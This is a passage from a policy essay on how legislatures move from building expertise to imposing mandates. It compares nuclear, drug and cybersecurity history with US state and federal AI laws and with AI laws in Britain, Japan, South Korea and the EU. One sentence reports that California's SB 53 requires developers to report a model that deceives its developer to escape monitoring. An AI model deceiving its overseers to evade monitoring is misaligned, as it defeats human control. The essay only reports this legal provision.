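Congress promoted and regulated nuclear power at the same time. In 1946 it gave a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, a monopoly over nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors, but only with a license from the commission, which also had the job of promoting the industry.

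Romer and Rosenthal's point about the fallback explains why companies accepted licensing so readily. If no bill had passed, they could not have owned a reactor at all, so they needed Congress to act even if that meant being licensed. A company that can already sell its product without permission can keep doing so if no bill passes, so it has less reason to accept licensing.

The commission's two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 it allowed construction of a reactor near Detroit, although its safety advisers had said there was too little information to show that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. Congress responded the next year by requiring the commission to publish such advice. The same law limited how much the industry would have to pay after an accident.

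Critics had proposed a separate regulator since the 1950s, but the Atomic Energy Commission resisted, as did Congress's powerful Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which strongly supported nuclear power. After years of public argument over reactor safety, Congress split the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research to another agency. The oil crisis also contributed to the split, because the Nixon administration wanted an agency devoted to energy research. Some supporters were therefore more concerned with energy supply than with safety.

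This case shows that a mandate can be weak when the agency enforcing it also wants the industry to grow, although it isn't an example of capacity building leading to a mandate.

### How a stalled drug bill became law

The federal Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned mislabeled and adulterated products, but it didn't require anyone to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist, thought the law would work mainly through expertise. His chemists would detect violations and explain them to the offenders, who would then comply (Junod, 2018, *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*).

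By 1933 FDA wanted a stronger law. Senator Royal Copeland introduced a bill that year, and drug makers and advertisers fought it. FDA's staff assembled the "Chamber of Horrors", as it became known, an exhibit of harmful products that the agency could not remove from sale, and women's organizations campaigned for the bill. The bill took five years and a day to get through Congress. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, called the process "a campaign of attrition". He thought some law was nearly always going to pass, and that the real fight was to stop opponents from removing its most important provisions.

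In the fall of 1937, a company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" on its label falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a limited time, the company could sell it.

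Historians disagree somewhat about how much the deaths changed. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) says that the parties had settled most of their arguments by 1937 and that the deaths sped up a stalled bill. The FDA's *Part II* adds that the disaster strengthened the drug provisions. In both accounts, the disaster affected a bill that already existed.

In 1962 Congress again strengthened drug regulation after a disaster. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent more than two years investigating the drug industry, mostly over high prices, and had a bill before Congress. That summer Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had used the 1938 law to keep it off the American market, but its distributor had given it to more than a thousand doctors for trials. Within months Congress passed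 a law that tightened control of drug trials, required companies to prove that their drugs worked, and ended automatic approval when the FDA did not respond.

The requirement to prove effectiveness, which came from Kefauver's bill, would not have stopped thalidomide, because the drug was dangerous but did work as a sedative. Congress also dropped Kefauver's main proposals to lower prices. A disaster can thus help pass a remedy for a somewhat different problem, while the provisions that companies dislike most still fail.

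### When do disasters lead to mandates?

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the legislative agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland examined why some earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents changed what Congress and other policymakers discussed and others did not. Focusing events are rare, harm people in a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at about the same time. Well-organized industries have no time to shape the story first, so they lose some of their usual advantage.

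Attention also depends on whether a group is ready to use the event. In lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland notes that several earthquakes led to policy changes, but he could find only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, with as much influence on state policy. Engineers and earth scientists had organized around earthquake safety and could propose building rules after each disaster, but no comparable group had organized around hurricanes. Birkland noted in a 1998 article that other groups try to contain an issue after an event. Companies, for example, can argue that an accident was a freak occurrence or that existing rules are enough.

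Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined the best-known case, the 1938 drug law, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). The poisonings that preceded the law mattered because Congress already had a bill and FDA already had experts who could explain what had gone wrong and what power they lacked. The common story, in which a tragedy outrages the public and politicians respond with regulation, leaves out the bill and the experts. Without them, the same deaths might have led only to a prosecution.

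The table applies this argument to other events. It includes the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, from one of Birkland's four categories.

| Event | Remedy already drafted | Expert agency | Harm | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous elixir, 1937 | Copeland's bill | FDA | 105 deaths | Passed a mandate in 1938 |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Kefauver's bill | FDA | Thousands of birth defects, nearly all abroad | Passed a mandate in 1962 |
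| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Liability bills under debate since the 1970s | Coast Guard | Severe pollution in Alaska | Passed a mandate in 1990 |
| Virus at the Saudi state oil company, 2012 | Lieberman and Collins's bill | Homeland Security Department | About 30,000 damaged computers abroad | Rejected the bill again |
| Theft of federal personnel records, 2015 | Information-sharing bill | Homeland Security Department | Data on more than 21 million people | Passed a voluntary program |
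| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Reporting law proposed by a 2020 commission | CISA | Fuel shortages in the Southeast | Passed a reporting mandate in 2022 |

A drafted remedy and an expert agency are not enough, because both were present in 2012 and 2015. When Lieberman asked the Senate to reconsider his bill in November, he cited the Saudi attack, which had come two weeks after the first vote, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Rejects Second Chance to Safeguard Most Critical Cyber Networks*. The bill still failed. The attack had cost Americans almost nothing, and the Chamber of Commerce had not changed its position.

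The successful mandates also applied to companies closely linked to the harm. Drug makers had sold the elixir, an oil company had spilled the oil, and the pipeline's owner had paid a ransom of the kind that companies must now report. The personnel records were stolen from the government's own computers, so the theft was a poor argument for regulating private firms. Harm to Americans helps a mandate pass, but thalidomide shows that a near miss can be enough if people can easily picture what would have happened.

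Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania reactor in 1979, is another exception. It caused no known deaths, and most of the new rules came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not need a new law to issue them. Within weeks of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration also used existing powers to order pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, while Congress took ten months to act. After a disaster, an agency that already has authority over an industry can be more useful to the public than one with only expertise.

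### Did capacity come first?

The claim that capacity building leads to mandates is partly right. For drugs and cybersecurity, the government already had experts who helped write the mandate and could carry it out. Genetic research and nanotechnology also had plenty of federally funded experts, but Congress passed no mandate specific to either. Expertise seems to make a mandate workable, but it doesn't seem to make Congress likely to pass one.

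Mandates can also create capacity. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* explains that the 1938 law changed the FDA from an agency that mainly confiscated bad drugs into one that increasingly evaluated new ones. Companies had to send the FDA their safety data, and the agency needed staff to read them. If a legislature waits for full expertise before it regulates, it may delay the regulation needed to produce that expertise.

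Five cases can't establish a general rule. All are well known, they concern different industries, and a different starting date would change several of the intervals. For instance, the 1906 drug law already imposed some duties on companies, so the 32-year interval ending in 1938 runs from a weak mandate to a stronger one. Hindsight also makes the outcomes look more certain than they were. In 1977, Time's *Doomsday* described federal legislation on recombinant DNA as "impending" and predicted that it would cover industry laboratories.

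AI resembles genetic research and cybersecurity more than nuclear power, since companies can develop it without permission and supply much of the evidence about its risks. Congress was ordering studies of it as early as 2003, when the nanotechnology act required researchers to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". In the 23 years since, the federal government has not imposed a safety mandate on AI developers. The wait is almost six years if counted from the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. That is slightly less than the gap between the 2014 cybersecurity laws and the reporting mandate.

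## What do the binding AI laws that passed in the United States have in common?

Congress passed a binding AI law for online platforms, California and New York passed frontier safety laws, and Colorado passed rules for automated decisions. Similar bills failed, and comparing them with these laws can suggest what it takes to pass a constraint. The most useful comparisons are between two versions of one law, because the state and most of the legislators stay the same while the duties change.

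### A federal rule that platforms could live with

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act creates seven offenses, three of which cover threats to publish an image, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Someone who threatens to publish a fake image faces up to 18 months in prison if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. When a published image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or caused it.

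Besides meeting the 48-hour deadline, platforms must offer a way to request removal and explain it in plain language. The FTC can seek civil penalties, which had a 2025 maximum of $53,088 per violation. Congress also gave the agency authority over nonprofit platforms, which are usually outside its jurisdiction, and shielded platforms from claims over lawful images that they remove in good faith. A platform that receives a doubtful request therefore takes less legal risk by deleting the image than by keeping it.

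The Senate passed the act by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. Its supporters included Melania Trump and Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the companies the act regulates also supported it. Critics argued that the removal rule was too broad and gave users no way to contest a platform's good-faith decision to delete a lawful post. The users who might lose a post are a scattered group, and Olson expected such groups to be badly organized.

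The removal rule may not cover AI images. The criminal provisions refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal provisions mention only the first. A court could conclude that Congress left forgeries out on purpose. The Congressional Research Service also gives the opposite argument, that the act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, so the removal rule covers it. It is also unclear whether Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, gives platforms a defense against the FTC.

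Enforcement has not settled either question. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the platform duties took effect in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. Four months later, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked the public to report platforms that missed the deadline. These steps can change how companies behave, but they don't test the penalties.

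### Deepfake laws in the states

Congress had many state examples to follow. Over the previous 12 years, states had passed laws against publishing intimate images without consent, and the highest courts of six states had upheld them against free-speech challenges. By May 2025, more than half of the states had legislated on deepfakes, especially sexual ones, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025).

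These bills also pass unusually often. In 2025, at least 28% of the deepfake and biometrics bills on the University of Florida's list passed. Figures cited by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the rate for all AI bills that year at roughly 10%. The two counts use different definitions, so the gap is approximate.

Deepfake laws have more trouble in court when they cover more than sexual images. Brookings reports that at least 16 states passed laws on election deepfakes in 2024, and a federal judge blocked California's the same year. Few people would defend a fake nude image of a classmate, but a fake video of a candidate can be satire or political argument, which the First Amendment strongly protects.

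In 2026, Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear nude. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the ban applies to the company that supplies the tool. In July, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and dislikes both the apps and the company, nevertheless called the ban "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional.

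### What California removed between SB 1047 and SB 53

California's two frontier bills had the same author, Senator Scott Wiener, and almost the same support in the state senate. SB 1047 passed the senate 30 to 9 and the assembly 48 to 16, according to an online encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The final senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53. Overriding the veto would have required 54 votes in the assembly, and California legislators have not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

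SB 1047 would have regulated a model from before its training until after its release. Under the final text in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer had to do the following:

1. Before training, it had to secure the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety protocol with a testing procedure.
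2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. It had to keep enough detail about its tests for outsiders to repeat them.
3. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.
4. Every year from 2026, it had to hire an outside auditor, and a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance.

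Cloud companies had duties as well. They would have had to identify any customer who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It contains no release ban, compulsory audit, shutdown requirement or rule for cloud companies. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch".

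The table sets the two California bills beside New York's RAISE Act, before and after the governor's changes.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that used over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, or costly modified versions | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
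| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New public body | Board of Frontier Models | Only a planning group for CalCompute, if funded | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
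| Final result | Vetoed in 2024 | Signed in 2025 | Signed in 2025 on condition of changes | In effect from January 2027 |

The penalties differ more than a reader would guess from the percentages. SB 1047 would have covered a model trained from scratch only if its computation cost more than $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation would have started at $10 million. For a model whose computation cost $1 billion, it would have been $100 million. These penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also have sought damages, punitive damages and a court order to stop the violation. SB 53 provides only the fine for breaches of its main duties.

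The definition of a reportable incident also changed. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or leads to a larger catastrophe that the act covers separately. State officials may therefore learn of a stolen model only after someone has used it to hurt people.

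SB 53 omits parts of SB 1047, but it also covers more models and adds new duties. It drops the $100 million cost test, so a model that uses the same amount of computation but costs less is covered. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

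The capacity-building part, CalCompute, survived almost unchanged, since nobody had much to gain by removing an unfunded plan. Protection for whistleblowers survived as well.

Newsom's stated reasons explain only part of the change. In his veto message, he objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of use, yet he signed SB 53, which singles out large models by the same computing threshold. He also said that California should not accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, and the expert group he convened afterwards met that objection. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* notes that some of the academics who led the group had opposed SB 1047. The group's report favored transparency over strict safety requirements.

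Companies had less to lose from SB 53 than from SB 1047, the previous year's bill. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, so the act made a voluntary practice mandatory. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, even after Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and limited when the attorney general could seek penalties.

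### How New York's governor changed the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 had similar aims to SB 53 but was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its $10 million and $30 million penalties equal SB 1047's percentages applied to a model costing $100 million. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, nonetheless described SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill, which was then awaiting the governor's decision.

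Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislative leaders promised to amend it early the next year, an arrangement available to New York governors. The threat of a veto gave her leverage, because legislators who refused her terms would probably have ended up with no law. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the amending bill, A 9449, as effective on January 1, 2027.

New York's final law constrains developers less than the version its legislators first passed, but it builds more government capacity. The changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is much stricter than California's 15 days. They also gained an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports.

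Later state action on frontier AI is harder to assess. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that California enacted another bill, SB 813, in 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let private organizations certify developers' safety practices and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Unless the final text changed a great deal, the law is more an inducement than a mandate. Mills also reports that a Connecticut AI law began to apply in October. Among other things, it requires employers to disclose in layoff notices whether AI was involved, which has little to do with frontier safety.

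### Colorado replaced its law before anyone had to obey it

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was the broadest AI mandate any state had passed. It covered "high-risk" systems used for important decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters. According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), developers and businesses that used the systems had to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination. The law also called for risk management programs and impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026.

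He put the law on the agenda of a special session in August 2025. Legislators offered four rival bills, and more than 150 lobbyists took part, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Consumer advocates and some technology companies reached a tentative deal, but it soon collapsed (KUNC, 2025), and Democrats were arguing with one another. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the original law's sponsor, then replaced his bill to rewrite the law with one that delayed it until June 30, 2026. The House approved the delay 48 to 14, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025).

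This time the status quo favored supporters of regulation, because opponents had to pass a new bill to get rid of the law, and in 2025 they couldn't agree on one. But a delay was easy to pass because it let everyone put off the decision. The delay also meant that nobody had yet benefited from the law, for example by using it to contest a rejected job application, so few voters would notice if it disappeared.

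In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it would require companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. Colorado's attorney general joined both in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. A magistrate judge then barred penalties for violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

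Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. At the signing, Rodriguez said his first law "was pretty aggressive," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

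| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Main idea | Prevent discrimination in advance | Tell people about automated decisions and let them respond |
| Developers | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Give business customers technical documentation and keep records |
| Businesses that use the system | Reasonable care, risk programs and impact assessments | Notify people, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer correction of data and human review |
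| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with 60 days to fix a violation where possible, until 2030 |
| First effective date | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

The replacement still binds companies. It applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, and to software that guides or assists a decision if it materially influences the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). By contrast, California's new rules on automated decisions apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment. Colorado legislators also settled how courts should divide fault under existing discrimination law. According to Vivek (2026), in *Summary of Legislation*, a developer isn't liable if a customer uses its system in a way the developer never intended, advertised or agreed to.

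Even the narrower law may start slowly. In October 2026 the attorney general published draft rules and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise doesn't bind a later attorney general, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. If the January date holds, Colorado will have enacted its first AI mandate more than two and a half years before any version of it applies.

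Vivek notes that Colorado convened several task forces between the two laws. The state passed a mandate before studying the issue and a weaker one afterward, the reverse of the order that supporters of capacity building expect. Legislators may have learned from the study, or the task forces may have given opponents more time to organize. Counts of enacted laws can also overstate regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's count of 27 state laws includes the 2024 act, which never took effect.

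### Testing five possible explanations

The table scores eight measures on five features that might help a binding law survive. It adds two 2025 California bills on chatbots and children, AB 1064 and SB 243, and a Virginia bill on high-risk AI. Several scores are matters of judgment.

| Measure | Identifiable victims | Narrow target | Low cost to large developers | Existing legal model | One-party control | Outcome |
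|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| SB 243, chatbots | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | In force |
| SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Colorado, 2026 | Partly | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Due in January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Replaced before it took effect |
| SB 1047 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Vetoed |
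| AB 1064, chatbots | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Vetoed |
| Virginia, 2025 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Vetoed |

Identifiable victims probably helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass, since a senator who opposed it would have had to justify that to a teenage victim. But SB 53 also passed, and it had no such victims because the catastrophes it addresses have not happened. Nor are victims enough to get a bill enacted, as two California chatbot bills show. Both responded to the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and Newsom decided on both on the same day in October 2025. He signed SB 243, which requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred developers from offering children chatbots that posed certain psychological risks, because he thought it might end up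 keeping minors from using chatbots at all.

The bills that became law differed from those that failed in how little they required companies to give up. SB 53 and SB 243 regulate how companies offer their products, whereas SB 1047 and AB 1064 could have kept a product off the market. A narrow target does not explain the difference, because the failed bills were narrow too. AB 1064 dealt with one product and one group of users, and SB 1047 would have covered only a handful of companies.

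Nearly every measure had some legal model, so having one doesn't separate successes from failures very well. Colorado's first law borrowed from the European Union's AI Act and was still replaced. Its replacement resembles American credit law, which has long required lenders to explain why they turned someone down. A legal model seems to help most when companies already follow it. Platforms already removed copyrighted material on request, and frontier developers already published safety frameworks.

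One-party control is a weak explanation for why these laws passed because it is so common. In 2025 a single party held the governor's office and both legislative chambers in about three-quarters of the states, so most state laws of any kind come from such governments. One-party control also didn't prevent the vetoes of SB 1047 and AB 1064. In 2026 Polis, a Democrat, vetoed a bill from Colorado's Democratic legislature that would have prohibited companies from using surveillance data to set prices and wages. Republican-controlled Texas also passed a binding law. Its first draft resembled Colorado's law, but Brookings reports that the sponsor rewrote it in March 2025 to focus on government agencies. The final act protects companies that find their own violations and follow a recognized risk framework, according to the Cato Institute.

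Governors matter more than party control in these cases. Newsom, Hochul and Polis each pushed for a milder law than their own party's legislators had passed, and in Virginia a Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill from a Democratic legislature because he feared it would discourage innovation. Voters and companies tend to hold a governor responsible for the whole state's economy, while an individual legislator can take credit for a strict bill and leave the economic risk to someone else. That fits Mayhew's account of position taking. It also suggests that winning a majority in both chambers is easier than getting the governor to accept a mandate.

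Low cost to large developers fits the outcomes best. The four measures that survived cost them little or a moderate amount, and the four that failed would have cost more. But legislators often lowered a bill's cost in order to pass it, so low cost is partly a result of the bargaining and can't fully explain its success. The explanation also risks being circular, because a lack of opposition from companies is one sign that a rule is cheap. SB 243 is a partial exception, since it lets injured users sue for damages, a liability that companies usually resist.

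Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is a harder exception to explain, because it passed even though it could force a large developer to change its product. Its supporters could point to real victims. If the ban survives xAI's lawsuit, it will show that a state can impose a costly rule on an AI company when the harm is vivid enough and few people will defend the product.

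## Does the same pattern appear in other countries?

Few legislatures have anything like the Senate's 60-vote rule or unanimous consent. If those procedures are the main reason Congress builds capacity and avoids mandates, countries without them should regulate AI companies more readily. Britain and Japan have not done so, while the European Union (EU), despite its slow lawmaking process, has passed the broadest binding AI law of any major economy.

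### Counting the actors who can say no

George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) offers a way to compare such different systems. A veto player is an actor whose agreement is necessary to change policy. Some, like the US Senate, get this power from a constitution. Others are parties in a governing coalition, which can refuse to support a bill. Tsebelis argued that policy changes less when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. A veto player whose views lie between those of two others adds no obstacle, because any change that satisfies both of them will also satisfy the one in the middle. Krehbiel's gridlock interval applies much the same idea to Congress.

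Veto player theory predicts how easily policy can change, but not in which direction. Veto players can block a research program as easily as a testing rule, so the theory explains a preference for capacity building only if at least one of them dislikes mandates specifically. Even a country with a single veto player may keep its current policy because that player is happy with it.

### A large British majority and no frontier bill

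Britain comes close to having one veto player, because the governing party normally controls the House of Commons and the House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but cannot kill them. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and that July it won 411 of the 650 seats in the Commons. But the government had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service grouped Britain with the United States as countries that had taken a "measured approach".

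No opposition party could have stopped the bill, so ministers must have chosen to wait. British newspapers reported that the ministers wanted to attract AI investment and stay close to the Trump administration. The cabinet combines an American committee chair's power to keep a bill from a vote with a governor's responsibility for the whole economy.

In 2023 Britain set up an institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with the voluntary cooperation of their developers. In 2025 Parliament made it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent. Much like the US federal government, Britain had a publicly funded testing body and a deepfake law at the end of 2025, but no binding requirements specific to frontier models.

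### Japan's AI law has no penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 focuses on capacity building more than almost any other AI law. Its 28 articles, available in English in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), direct the national government to fund research, share computing facilities, train specialists and write a national AI plan. A new headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of the whole cabinet, drafts the plan.

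Article 7 is the only article addressed to businesses that develop or use AI. They are to "endeavor" to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. The article doesn't define cooperation or set a deadline, and no article provides a penalty. Citizens are also to endeavor to deepen their understanding of AI.

The act acknowledges that AI can cause harm. It requires the government to issue guidelines, analyze cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and advise companies based on what it learns. Japanese ministries have a long tradition of informal guidance that companies usually follow, so a law without fines may change more conduct in Japan than it would in the United States.

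According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Japanese government signaled a preference for strong regulation in early 2024. A year later, the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* stated the aim of becoming "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". The cabinet's own bill contained no penalties, so their absence can't be explained by the governing coalition's need for some opposition votes to pass the act after it lost its lower house majority in October 2024.

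### South Korea combined promotion with duties

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and binds companies. The table sorts the articles of this act and Japan's AI law by subject. The Korean counts are based on the article titles in the official list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which administers the act.

| Subject of the article | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
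| Purpose, definitions, scope and principles | 3 | 5 |
| Government plans, bodies and coordination | 15 | 7 |
| Support for research, education and industry | 5 | 18 |
| Guidelines, ethics and voluntary measures | 2 | 4 |
| Duties or expectations of private parties | 3 | 6 |
| Investigations, penalties and administration | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 46 |

In Japan, 71% of the articles cover plans, institutions and support, compared with 54% in Korea. Three of the Korean articles have numbers such as 17-2 because legislators added them after the act passed. All three are about support. One helps pay for AI products and services, and the other two concern research institutes.

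The Korean duties are fairly broad on paper. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, translates the main articles:

- Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are using AI and label what it produces.
- "High-impact" AI, used in areas such as hiring, loans, medical devices and nuclear plants, requires a risk management plan, human oversight and records.
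- Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 computing operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry. The system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a broad risk.
- Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

A company must also "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects people's fundamental rights, but it faces no sanction if it doesn't. For the other duties, the ministry can order a company to correct a violation or suspend the activity, and can fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is 50 times as high. A suspension order could cost a large company far more than the Korean fine.

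The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* explains that the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. In October 2025, the technology trade association CCIA (2025) had asked for a pause of at least six months and preferably a year. A bill to postpone the regulatory articles for three years had won too little support in committee. The ministry thus gave companies a good part of the delay that the legislature had not approved.

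The ministry also narrowed the law through its guidelines, which usually classify a business that uses AI in its own work as a protected "user", not a regulated company. Park gives the example of a firm that screens job applicants with software it has bought. The act requires the software's supplier to protect the hiring firm but gives little protection to the applicants the software may reject. Most systems that keep a human in charge of the decision also fell outside the high-impact category. According to the ministry, few products other than highly autonomous cars currently qualify.

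### Why Korean legislators accepted the duties

Korean ministry officials told Park informally that the ministry mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, but it needed the duties to win over citizen groups and progressive legislators. An earlier bill included the principle "allow first, regulate later". Citizen groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill expired with the Assembly's term in 2024. The next Assembly removed the principle. Choi reports in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that this Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the result with overwhelming support from both sides on December 26, 2024, weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Seoulz reports that 260 of the 300 members voted in favor.

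In Congress, the easiest way to save such a bill is to drop its duties. In Korea, a law that only promoted AI was controversial, and supporters of regulation had enough influence to delay it until it included duties, though not strict ones.

Park adds that the ministry gained from regulating. The division that handles AI descends from a telecommunications regulator, which had already extended its authority from phone companies to internet platforms, and a law covering every industry gave it a claim to AI before other ministries could make theirs. Park is not neutral, since he advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the EU and later helped draft proposals to amend the act. Still, the motive he describes is plausible. It has no close equivalent in Washington, where agencies cannot introduce bills and no agency has an obvious claim to regulate AI as a whole.

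Domestic companies help explain why the duties are mild. Korea has large internet companies of its own, such as Naver, which handles about 63% of local searches, compared with Google's 30%. Park considers their survival a critical reason why Korea departed from the European model. The duties for the most powerful systems were less of a problem for Korean companies because, when Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the computing threshold, while a few American ones probably had.

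Legislators are still rewriting the act. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, public bodies must consider AI products first when they buy, and people who have trouble using AI receive support, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Stricter proposals were pending. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the act in about six weeks that summer. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, while another would exempt simple photo edits from labeling.

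### How the EU passed a binding law

The EU's AI Act is the strongest counterexample to the idea that legislatures avoid constraining AI companies. It bans some uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, education and policing. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The largest fines, for banned practices, reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

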